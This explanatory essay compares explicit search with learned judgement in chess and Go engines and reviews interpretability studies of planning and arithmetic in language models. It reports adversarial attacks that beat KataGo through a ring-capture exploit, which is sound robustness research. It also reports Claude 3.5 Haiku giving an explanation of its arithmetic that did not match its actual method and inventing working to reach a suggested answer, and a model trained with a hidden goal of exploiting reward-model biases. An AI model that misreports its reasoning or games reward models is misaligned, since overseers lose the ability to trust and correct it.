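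The cause is that computers round after each step of a sum, so the order of the steps matters. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. In a language model, such differences are usually tiny, but when two possible next pieces of text are almost equally likely, they can change which one is more likely. All the text after that point may then differ too.

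The answers differed mainly because of how servers group requests, He and colleagues found. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds up the numbers for each request. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Many engineers had instead blamed chips that do thousands of sums at once and finish them in an unpredictable order. When the team rewrote the calculations so that batch size made no difference, all thousand answers came out the same. The new calculations were slower. In a test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

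Explicit optimisers can have a similar problem. A routing program that returns the best route it has found after sixty seconds may return a worse one when the computer is busy. Engineers can make either kind of system repeatable if they accept the drawbacks, but a user who wants to know what it will do with a new input still has to run it.

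## Search and trained judgement in board games

Board games allow the cleanest comparison between explicit search and trained judgement. The rules define exactly what counts as winning, both kinds of program can play the same game, and each can be rated from thousands of results. Researchers can also switch off the search in a program that uses both and see how much worse it plays.

### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

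Minimax is the standard search method for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose White can play A or B, and Black has two possible replies to each. Each number is the value of the resulting position to White.

| White's move | Black's first reply | Black's second reply |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 9 |

Black picks whichever reply is worse for White, so A is worth 3 and B is worth 2. Move B could lead to the 9 only if Black played badly. White therefore plays A, since max(min(3, 5), min(2, 9)) = max(3, 2) = 3.

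A program that reads the table row by row can reach this answer without looking at the 9. From the first row, it calculates that A guarantees 3. In the second row, Black can answer B with a position worth 2, so B is worth at most 2 and the program can reject it. This is called alpha-beta pruning. Alpha is the score White can already guarantee (here 3), and beta is the score Black can already hold White to in the current branch (here 2). Once alpha is at least as large as beta, nothing else in the branch can affect the choice. The result is always the same as that of a full minimax search, but how much the program can skip depends on the order of the moves. If it had started with B, it would have needed all four numbers.

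A chess position has about 30 legal moves, so three moves by each side make about 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences. With perfect move ordering, alpha-beta has to examine only about 54,000 of the positions at the end of these sequences. Even so, no program can search from the opening to the end of the game. Programs stop at some depth and use an evaluation function to estimate how good each position is. The search depends on this estimate, which is a heuristic. If the 3 in the table is wrong and White is losing there, minimax will still choose A, by valid inference from a false premise. Searching further may expose the mistake, because later positions are often easier to judge.

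### How the strongest programs combine the two

Programmers used to write evaluation functions by hand, giving points for pieces, king safety and other features. Stockfish, a free chess program that has led the rating lists for years, gained a small neural network for evaluating positions in August 2020. Its developers removed the handwritten evaluation in Stockfish 16.1. The network in Stockfish 19, the latest major release, learned from hundreds of billions of positions. Stockfish still uses alpha-beta search, and on the most powerful hardware Stockfish 18 could examine more than 500 million positions a second.

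AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, relies more heavily on its network. The network takes in a position and produces two things: a policy, which is a probability for each legal move, and a value, which is an estimate of the final result. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses both. It repeatedly follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a new position, asks the network for a value, and updates the average value of every move along the way. At each step it picks the move with the highest total of

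average value so far + c × policy probability × √(total visits) ÷ (1 + visits to this move),

where c is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

Suppose c is 1, and the policy gives move A a probability of 0.8 and move B 0.2. After 100 visits, A has had 91 with an average value of 0.50, and B has had 9 with an average of 0.40. A's total is 0.50 + 0.8 × 10/92, or about 0.59, and B's is 0.40 + 0.2 × 10/10, or 0.60. The next visit goes to B, although both the policy and the results so far favour A. If the search finds a win after B, B's average will rise and the search will switch to it. When the search ends, the program plays the move with the most visits.

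The search also trains the network. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes the process for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. The program plays against itself, and training moves the network's policy towards the search's visit counts and its value estimates towards the results of the games. A better network improves the search, which provides better examples for the next round of training. This was especially useful in Go. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody had managed to write successful heuristics for Go by hand.

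Good judgement can replace much of the search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero beat the Stockfish of the time at chess while searching 80,000 positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million. Each kind of engine has since adopted methods from the other, and a Leela network now scores the positions used to train Stockfish's evaluation. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela. Leela has still won some tournaments ahead of Stockfish, including a knockout cup in which it beat Stockfish in the final.

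### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play chess without search. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, with 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion examples. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict Stockfish's estimates. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and chooses the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

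The largest version, with 270 million weights, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. It cannot have done this by memorising positions, because almost every game soon reaches one that was not in the training data. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids the word "grandmaster" for networks of this kind. Online ratings are well above over-the-board tournament ratings, and nobody has tested these networks in slow games, where human opponents have time to calculate.

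The same network was rated only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that ratings earned against people and against programs may not be comparable, that people resign lost positions where programs would play on, and that programs punish tactical mistakes more reliably than people do.

Their tournament also compared the same networks with and without search. AlphaZero's value network had an Elo rating of 1992 alone and 2470 with a search of 400 simulated lines per move. Leela's rating rose from 2418 to 2858. By the Elo formula, each searching version should take at least 92 per cent of the points against its own network alone.

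The transformer's failures help explain the difference. Chess masters who reviewed its games found that most of its losses to programs each came from a single tactical blunder. In one game it took a pawn with its bishop, and White advanced another pawn and won the bishop. Searching two moves ahead for each side would have revealed the capture.

The network also played inconsistently when it was winning easily. Stockfish reports a forced checkmate as a number of moves, but Ruoss and colleagues had converted all such reports to a 100 per cent chance of winning, so mate in three and mate in five received the same score. The program could start one winning plan, switch to another on the next move, and eventually draw or even lose. To prevent this, when the network's top five moves all scored above 99 per cent and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this, Stockfish chose among them. The program therefore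 used some explicit search to finish won games.

Another weakness was that the network received only the current board position, so it could not detect that a move would repeat a position for the third time, which gives a draw. The researchers added a check for this, but it covered only one move ahead, so an opponent could still force a repetition later.

Later networks are stronger and use less computation. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a network designed around the geometry of the chessboard and trained on the results of Leela's searches. The network chooses a move in a single run, without trying each legal move separately. It scored 2374, compared with 2299 for the earlier network on the same scale, and used about a fiftieth of the computation.

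It still does worse when a win is more moves away. Miłosz and colleagues gave it positions with a forced checkmate and counted a success only if it found a winning move at every step. It solved 99.9 per cent of mates in one, 92.6 per cent of mates in three, 77.2 per cent of mates in four and 58.0 per cent of mates in five. An exhaustive search to the required depth finds every forced mate, because the rules define checkmate and the search doesn't have to estimate it.

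A program that samples its moves from a network's probabilities can miss a mate in one. In a position with 24 legal moves, only one of which gave mate, the network assigned that move a probability of 68.7 per cent and a harmless check 26.6 per cent. A program that always takes the most likely move will play the mate, while one that samples will miss it almost a third of the time.

Further training through self-play raised success on mates in four from 77 to 81 per cent, with at most a small gain in playing strength. When Miłosz and colleagues instead trained a copy only on puzzles, which are positions that contain a winning trick, its puzzle score rose from 93.9 to 96.8 per cent but its rating fell by about 258 points. Anyone who judged the copy by its puzzle score would have wrongly concluded that it had become better at chess overall.

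A "searchless" program runs no explicit search around its network, but the network itself may look ahead. Researchers have found evidence of look-ahead inside a Leela network. Such a network still does a fixed amount of computation for each position, whereas an explicit search can continue for longer when a position is difficult.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and try to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a neural network with tree search, as AlphaZero does, and is far stronger than any human professional.

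Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo. The attacker learned from games against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network about any position but could not read the network's weights. When the attacker searched, it used that network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas minimax assumes the best possible reply. The difference matters if the opponent has a consistent weakness. In the earlier table, White should play B if White knows that Black always chooses the second reply, because White then gets 9.

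The first attack exploited the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacker got KataGo's network to pass while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all of the next thousand games.

The researchers trained a new attacker against the patched version, using about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. It found a more serious weakness. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. The attacker then surrounds KataGo's ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't use them, and loses it. For most of such a game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning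 at above 99 per cent. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

Search made KataGo harder to beat, but the attacker still won most games. It won all 1,000 games against the unpatched network without search, and 97 per cent when KataGo made 4,096 visits per move, already a superhuman setting. At a million visits it won 82 per cent, and at ten million 72 per cent. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the true rate at ten million could be anywhere from about 58 to 84 per cent. At that setting a move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. More search improves KataGo's judgement of the decisive positions, but the network both guides the search and evaluates the positions it reaches. If it misjudges rings in general, the same error affects much of the search.

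The attacker plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. No single rating scale can represent these results. A spectator who can usually predict that the stronger player will win, without predicting the moves, would wrongly expect KataGo to beat the attacker.

People could copy the attack because it is a general plan that doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves or on deep calculation. The attacker gained nothing from searching beyond 600 visits per move. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied its games and then won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine free stones, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have used the method against several other leading Go programs.

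### Attempts at defence

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. The original attacker won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023 that used only 32 visits per move. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the new network, it began to win again with a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. In one, they trained a KataGo network and an attacker in turn for nine rounds, so that the defender faced each new version of the attack. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They suspected that a convolutional network might have trouble recognising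 a large ring because it works from local patches.

The results below, which include one from the project summary *Beyond the Board*, are for new attackers trained against each defence.

| Program attacked | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
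| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | *Beyond the Board* |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

Every defence in the table lost a substantial share of games at settings where the defender normally plays at or above the level of the best humans. The rows don't form a trend, because the attackers differ in method and training time. The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, another new attacker won 81 per cent of games when the defender made 512 visits per move, but only 4 per cent at 4,096.

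Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 network. KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit. The sacrifice apparently depended on a recapture that was illegal because it would have repeated an earlier position. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network receives a marker for moves the rule forbids. An attack exploiting this weakness won 91 per cent of games against KataGo at 512 visits, but worked less well against deeper search.

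Defending against one known attack was easy, but the defence did not extend to rings of a different size or with different stones inside, which people find no harder to handle. The vision transformer result suggests that the convolutional design did not cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits their shared weakness. KataGo's main training run had moved to transformer models by September 2026, but the earlier experiment gives little reason to expect that change alone to remove the weakness.

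Game theorists call this kind of weakness exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent can gain against a player than against perfect play. Average results can hide differences in exploitability. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock is completely exploitable and one who chooses evenly at random is not exploitable at all, but both do equally well against an opponent who plays at random.

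The same thing happens in more complicated games. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that agents for a digital card game were closely matched against each other but 28 points apart against a program trained to exploit them, although each defence had only one such test. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training against a varied population of opponents made Street Fighter agents less exploitable, but a specially trained opponent still learned to beat every one of them more often than not.

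KataGo's errors are also systematic. They recur whenever an opponent builds a certain kind of ring, so they are closer to statistical bias than to variance. The low error rate in ordinary games did not reveal them, because such rings almost never occurred there. The smallest of Ruoss and colleagues' three main networks, with 9 million weights, had a milder version of the problem. Its rating against other programs fell from 2054 to 1539 in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the starting position but keeps the same pieces and nearly the same rules.

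### Why games may mislead

Search has an advantage in games that it often lacks elsewhere. A chess program can compute exactly how each move changes the board, and if it searches far enough it reaches checkmate or a draw, where the rules determine the result and the network's estimate is no longer required. A program that plans a marketing campaign or advises a patient has no such final position, so it can only search for plans that score well on someone's estimate of what is good.

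More search can make the choice worse when the scoring function makes errors. Suppose a program compares 1,000 equally good plans, and its scoring function makes an independent, normally distributed error on each. On average, the plan with the highest score will be overrated by a little more than three standard deviations of that error. Comparing more plans increases the overestimate. If some plans score highly because they exploit a flaw in the scoring function, as the attacker exploited KataGo, a more thorough search is more likely to find them. Even in chess, converting every forced mate to 100 per cent removed a distinction that the player needed.

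Mistakes are also easy to identify in games, because the rules specify the goal. KataGo's loss of its ring of stones was clearly a mistake. Outside games, the goal may be in doubt, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it can't be determined from behaviour alone.

Go may understate the difficulty of making systems reliable. Tseng and colleagues chose it as a favourable case because the program is far better than people on average, an opponent can only place stones or pass, and training already consists of playing against an opponent. Language models have none of these advantages to the same degree. But Wang and colleagues allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and their attacker could practise against a frozen copy for as long as it needed. A network that plans delivery routes will rarely face an opponent like that, but a public chatbot faces many people looking for weaknesses,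 and anyone who finds one can use it repeatedly until the developer changes the system.

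## Heuristics and planning found inside networks

A chess network that plays well without a search program may be applying excellent rules of thumb, or it may have learned to work out future moves. Both could lead to the same move, so researchers try to tell them apart by studying the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. Unlike the network's weights, which are fixed after training, activations change with the input.

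### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small separate model that extracts information from a network's activations. Suppose that on a thousand mornings, half of them with roadworks, researchers record the activations of a network that chooses delivery routes. They then fit a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups. If the sum also works on new mornings, the activations contain information about roadworks. The network may still not use that information. Its choice of route could depend only on the day of the week, while traces of the roadworks remain in the activations because the roadworks were part of the input.

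Probes can also suggest a plan where there is none. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a probe could predict the future output of a model that only writes the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, although that task requires no planning.

In an intervention, researchers change an activation and compare the network's output before and after. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs, one with roadworks and one without, and copy a chosen activation from the first run into the second. If the network now avoids the town road even though the second input has no roadworks, that activation affects the choice. In ablation, they set an activation to zero or to its average and see what the network can no longer do. In steering, they strengthen or weaken an activity pattern that seems to represent a concept.

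Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied the same language models with probes and with patching, and the two methods gave different results. They gave each model the first line of a rhyming couplet, for instance one ending in "fright", and examined the activations at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. In the largest model they tested from each of three families, a probe could read the coming rhyme much better at the line break than a word later. They then patched in line-break activations from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma 3, with 27 billion weights, switched to the new rhyme in 63 per cent of attempts at the most effective layer, though this figure comes from only five pairs of poems and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 78 per cent. Qwen3, with 32 billion, and Llama 3.1, with 70 billion, almost never switched, because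 they took the rhyme directly from the last word of the first line when they needed it.

Interventions can mislead too. If a network has several ways of reaching an answer, removing one changes little even if the network normally uses it. Researchers also often have to push activations to several times their usual strength before the output changes. This shows that the activation can affect the output, but it is weaker evidence of how much it does so on ordinary inputs.

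### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Children learn a procedure for adding and subtracting that works for numbers of any length. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models learn one too. They studied how four open models, the largest with 70 billion weights, complete sums such as "226 − 68 =" in a single step, without writing any working.

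They patched in activations from other sums, such as "21 + 17 =", to find which parts of each network mattered. In the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, the parts they identified accounted for 96 per cent of its performance. They then looked at single neurons, each of which computes one number from the numbers in the layer before. In the layers that produce the answer, about 200 neurons per layer, or roughly 1.5 per cent, were enough.

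Most of these neurons followed a recognisable rule. One was active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Suppose a second neuron raises the scores of numbers ending in 8, and a third raises those of numbers between 140 and 160. None of these rules alone gives the answer to 226 − 68, but 158 is the only number whose score all three raise, so it gets the highest total. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Their categories of rules covered 91 per cent of the important neurons for each type of sum.

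To test whether the model relied on these rules, the researchers switched off all the neurons belonging to one rule at a time. On sums that the rule applied to, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95 per cent, and it fell less on other sums. The model still got many answers right because several other rules supported each answer. In another model, Pythia, switching off just 25 relevant neurons per layer for each sum reduced accuracy almost to zero. Pythia's developers had saved copies of it throughout training, and the same test had a similar effect on the earliest copy that could do arithmetic well, so the rules had not replaced an earlier, more general method.

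These models sometimes got subtraction wrong, which a correct procedure never would. Slightly more rules applied, on average, to the sums the model got wrong, but they supported the right answer less strongly. Nikankin and colleagues had expected to find that too few rules applied. The researchers devised the categories of rule themselves, and the models they studied read a number such as 226 as one unit, which makes column-by-column methods difficult. Models that read digits separately might learn something else, and any model can avoid the problem by running a calculator.

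Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a replacement model that approximates Haiku's computation using 30 million features, each meant to respond to one recognisable concept. They then traced which features influenced which others.

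"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two parallel paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. One estimates the size of the answer: features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit using what amounts to a memorised table, in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so Haiku answers 95.

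This works whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. An estimate of 89 would be closer to 85 than to the true sum of 95, so the answer would be wrong by ten. An approximate rule and a small table can give exact answers for a wide range of sums, and someone who saw only correct answers could not tell this method from carrying digits.

The table entry for 6 and 9 also works in texts that contain no plus sign, so the heuristic goes beyond memorising sums. It was active when Haiku had to predict the year of a journal's volume 36 in an academic citation. Adding 36 to the year before the journal's founding, which ended in 9, gives a year ending in 5, in this case 1995. Replacing the entry with the one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

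### Computation and explanation

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But the traced computation contained the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model having learned the two skills separately. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text and to do sums through whatever changes to its weights reduced its errors, and nothing required its explanations to match its method.

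Working shown before the answer can also mislead. In another case, Haiku received a maths problem with a suggested answer. According to the trace, it worked backwards from that answer and invented an intermediate value that would lead to it. To a reader, the working would have looked like an ordinary calculation.

Written reasoning is still useful when a problem takes more steps than a network can perform at once, because the model has to write down intermediate results that later steps depend on. More capable models need to do this less often. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also reports that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol.

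### An exact method for clock arithmetic

Networks can also learn exact algorithms. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition, in which totals wrap round like the hours on a clock: eight hours after 7 o'clock is 3 o'clock. They found that the networks turn each number into an angle and add the angles.

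On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 becomes 210 degrees and 8 becomes 240 degrees. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are about −0.87 and −0.50 for 7, and −0.50 and −0.87 for 8. It combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The cosine of the total is 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the sine is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, so the total is an angle of 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. The network then uses another identity to give every possible answer a score equal to the cosine of its angular distance from the total, as *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes. The right answer scores 1, the highest possible value.

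With only one angle per hour, the neighbouring answers score nearly as well. The network therefore repeats the calculation with other angles. If it also uses 150 degrees per hour, the scores are:

| Possible answer | At 30° per hour | At 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 9 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

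The margin over the closest alternative grows from 0.13 to 1.00. The networks Nanda and colleagues studied used between three and eight such rates of turning. Ablating these components confirmed that the networks depended on them.

The study also explained grokking, in which a network first memorises the sums in its training data and fails on all others, then much later starts to get new sums right, apparently all at once. Inside the network, the change was gradual. The trigonometric method grew stronger while the network still relied mostly on memorised answers, which training later removed. For most of that time, the score on new sums did not improve.

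However, networks can learn different methods for the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings produced qualitatively different mechanisms for the same modular sums. A large model may also use more than one method. Lindsey and colleagues cite a study that found a version of the clock method contributing to ordinary addition in language models, while Nikankin and colleagues regard such mechanisms as part of a larger collection of rules.

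A network that uses an exact method is not necessarily an optimiser. This one computes a sum, as a pocket calculator does, without comparing possible actions. Researchers looking for networks that do make such comparisons have mostly studied games.

### Looking ahead in chess

The Leela chess network keeps a separate set of activations for each square of the board. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) used this to test which squares affect its next move. They chose puzzles with a single best line of play that would be hard to solve without considering later moves. They then replaced the activations on one square at a time with those from a different position and measured how far the odds of the correct first move fell.

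Some of the largest falls came from the squares where pieces would land later in the winning line, so in these positions the network used information about future moves to choose the present one. Ablating the parts of the network that carry information between squares gave further evidence of this, and a probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy.

Jenner and colleagues acknowledged that they examined one line of play at a time and did not test whether Leela compares several, which they would call search. They also had no account of the algorithm, and they had selected positions in which looking ahead was especially likely. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and gave evidence that it considers more than one sequence, but how it did so varied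 greatly from position to position.

Even when look-ahead is working, it may not determine the move, so finding the mechanism is not enough to predict what Leela will play. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examined puzzles that Leela solves partway through its layers but gets wrong in its final output. It repeated the interventions of Jenner and colleagues on these puzzles and found that the look-ahead mechanism still operated, but learned preferences for other kinds of move overrode it.

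### Plans formed and revised in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes round a small warehouse until each one stands on a marked square. The game is a good test of planning because boxes cannot be pulled, and a careless push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes around a warehouse, from rewards alone. It had no search procedure and no built-in description of how the warehouse changes after a move. The researchers used probes to read from the network's activations where it would go and where it would push the boxes. They watched these plans develop as the network computed, then changed the activations to represent a different plan, and the network's behaviour changed accordingly. During training, the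 plans emerged at about the same time as the network began to play better when given extra time to compute before moving, which would be of little use to a fixed set of reflexes.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism in a Sokoban network of this general type. The network stores future moves in particular sets of activations, which act as a map of planned directions. Some of its weights extend a path one step at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares. If a path runs into an obstacle, a negative value appears there, and the same weights carry it back along the path, cancelling the last few steps so that another route can form in their place. Programmers call this backtracking and usually have to write it into a search program themselves.

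This is the clearest case so far of a network learning to propose, reject and replace plans. However, the network is small, the grid is simple, and the mechanism has been only partly described. The marked squares are also always visible, so the network's success does not show what it would aim for if reward stopped depending on them. In the maze example from Hubinger and colleagues, a network that could plan well might use that ability to reach red furniture instead of doors.

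### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, about seeing a carrot and having to "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for two possible last words, "rabbit" and "habit", were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers had expected it to start the line and look for a rhyme only when it got near the end.

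When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". The features also affected earlier words, including the "like" in a comparison that ended with "rabbit". In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Haiku ended the next line with the inserted word in 70 per cent of cases. For example, after a first line about moonlight, it wrote about a green meadow instead of the peaceful night it had described before.

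*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports features for planned words in only about half of the poems examined. Claude 3.5 Haiku may not have planned ahead in the others, or the replacement model used to study it may have missed the relevant features.

Studies of open models in 2026 make planning look less common. Hanna and Ameisen say a model is planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word, and the same representation shapes the words in between so that they lead up to it. They started with a very short plan, in which a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" must choose "an" before it writes "accountant". Of the five Qwen3 models they tested in detail, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, only the largest reliably chose "an" when it was correct, and the two smallest always chose "a". Switching off the features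 for "accountant" made "an" less likely, and strengthening such features in models that had failed made it more likely.

Couplets were harder. When Hanna and Ameisen steered the larger models towards a new rhyme, the models produced it about 40 per cent of the time. Without steering, they rhymed about 60 per cent of the time. To test whether the rest of the steered line had prepared for the new rhyme, the researchers removed its last word and had the steered model complete both this line and the original one. The model was no more likely to produce the new rhyme after the steered line than after the original. The models seemed to write most of the line without preparing for its ending, then use the first line to find the sound to match.

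*What's the plan?* (2026), which tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, reports much more widespread evidence of implicit planning. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as planning. A model that keeps the rhyme available at the last word of the first line has information about later text, but it may not have chosen a word to end the second line and written towards it. Findings from one model family also may not apply to another. In Ma and Rui's patching experiments, Llama made almost no use of the line break, even though it had more than twice as many weights as Gemma.

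Within the Qwen family, both parts of planning improved with size. Hanna and Ameisen suggest why next-word training might produce so little planning. If a model writes "a" where the text has "an", training supplies the correct "an" before the model predicts the next word, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. In reinforcement learning on whole answers it does have to, which may encourage more planning. The strongest current models have had a great deal of such training and are much more capable than the models in these poetry experiments, so the results probably understate how far ahead current models can plan.

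### How close this comes to a learned optimiser

Hubinger and colleagues define a learned optimiser as a system that searches according to an objective of its own, so representing the future is not enough to qualify. The Sokoban network does something close to searching, and Haiku had at least two candidate words available and favoured one. But the targets in these studies are narrow (a winning line, some marked squares, a rhyme for one line of verse), whereas a general worry about learned optimisers concerns objectives that persist across many tasks.

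Lindsey and colleagues examined a language model that researchers had deliberately trained to have a hidden goal. The goal was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate answers during reinforcement learning, by exploiting their known biases. Features for those biases were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, even where they were irrelevant. Fine-tuning can therefore attach a lasting concern to a model's role as an assistant. However, people chose this concern, and its constant presence does not show that the model searched for plans to serve it.

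A stronger test would identify an objective inside a language model, change it, and check whether the model's plans changed to suit the new objective in several unrelated tasks. None of the language-model studies here did that. They show that training can produce planning, including some that nobody programmed and that the model doesn't write down. They give much less support for treating a commercial language model as an optimiser with a single objective.

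### How much of a network anyone can describe

The examples above are cases where the tracing method worked. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then described only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The replacement model doesn't reproduce the original exactly, and it copies the original's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, without explaining them.

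Researchers built a replacement because single neurons had seemed too confusing to study. In one image network, for example, the same neuron responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was that networks have more concepts to represent than neurons, so they pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Researchers concluded that they had to separate neurons into features before they could understand the network.

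Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), argues that this was mostly a misreading. He helped to find some of the original examples and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape found in both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues estimate that roughly 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and they do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI counted only about 1.7 per cent of neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

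The figure depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters in sequence. He considers this a single job that has branched out, though a stricter judge could count two.

Other studies broadly support this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that tracing a computation through ordinary neurons takes no more parts than tracing it through learned features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model was active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John,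 and added "John" to the output in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of these represented something related to the fact.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether short descriptions of neurons can be used to predict when those neurons are active. Given only a description, another AI model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in one large set of neurons, the original model's average penalty for next-word prediction rose by only 2.9 per cent.

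This average could hide important failures. If the penalty started at 2.0, a 2.9 per cent rise adds an average of 0.058 per word. That could mean every word became slightly harder to predict, or that one word in a hundred became about 330 times less likely while the rest stayed the same. If that word was "not", the answer would mean the opposite.

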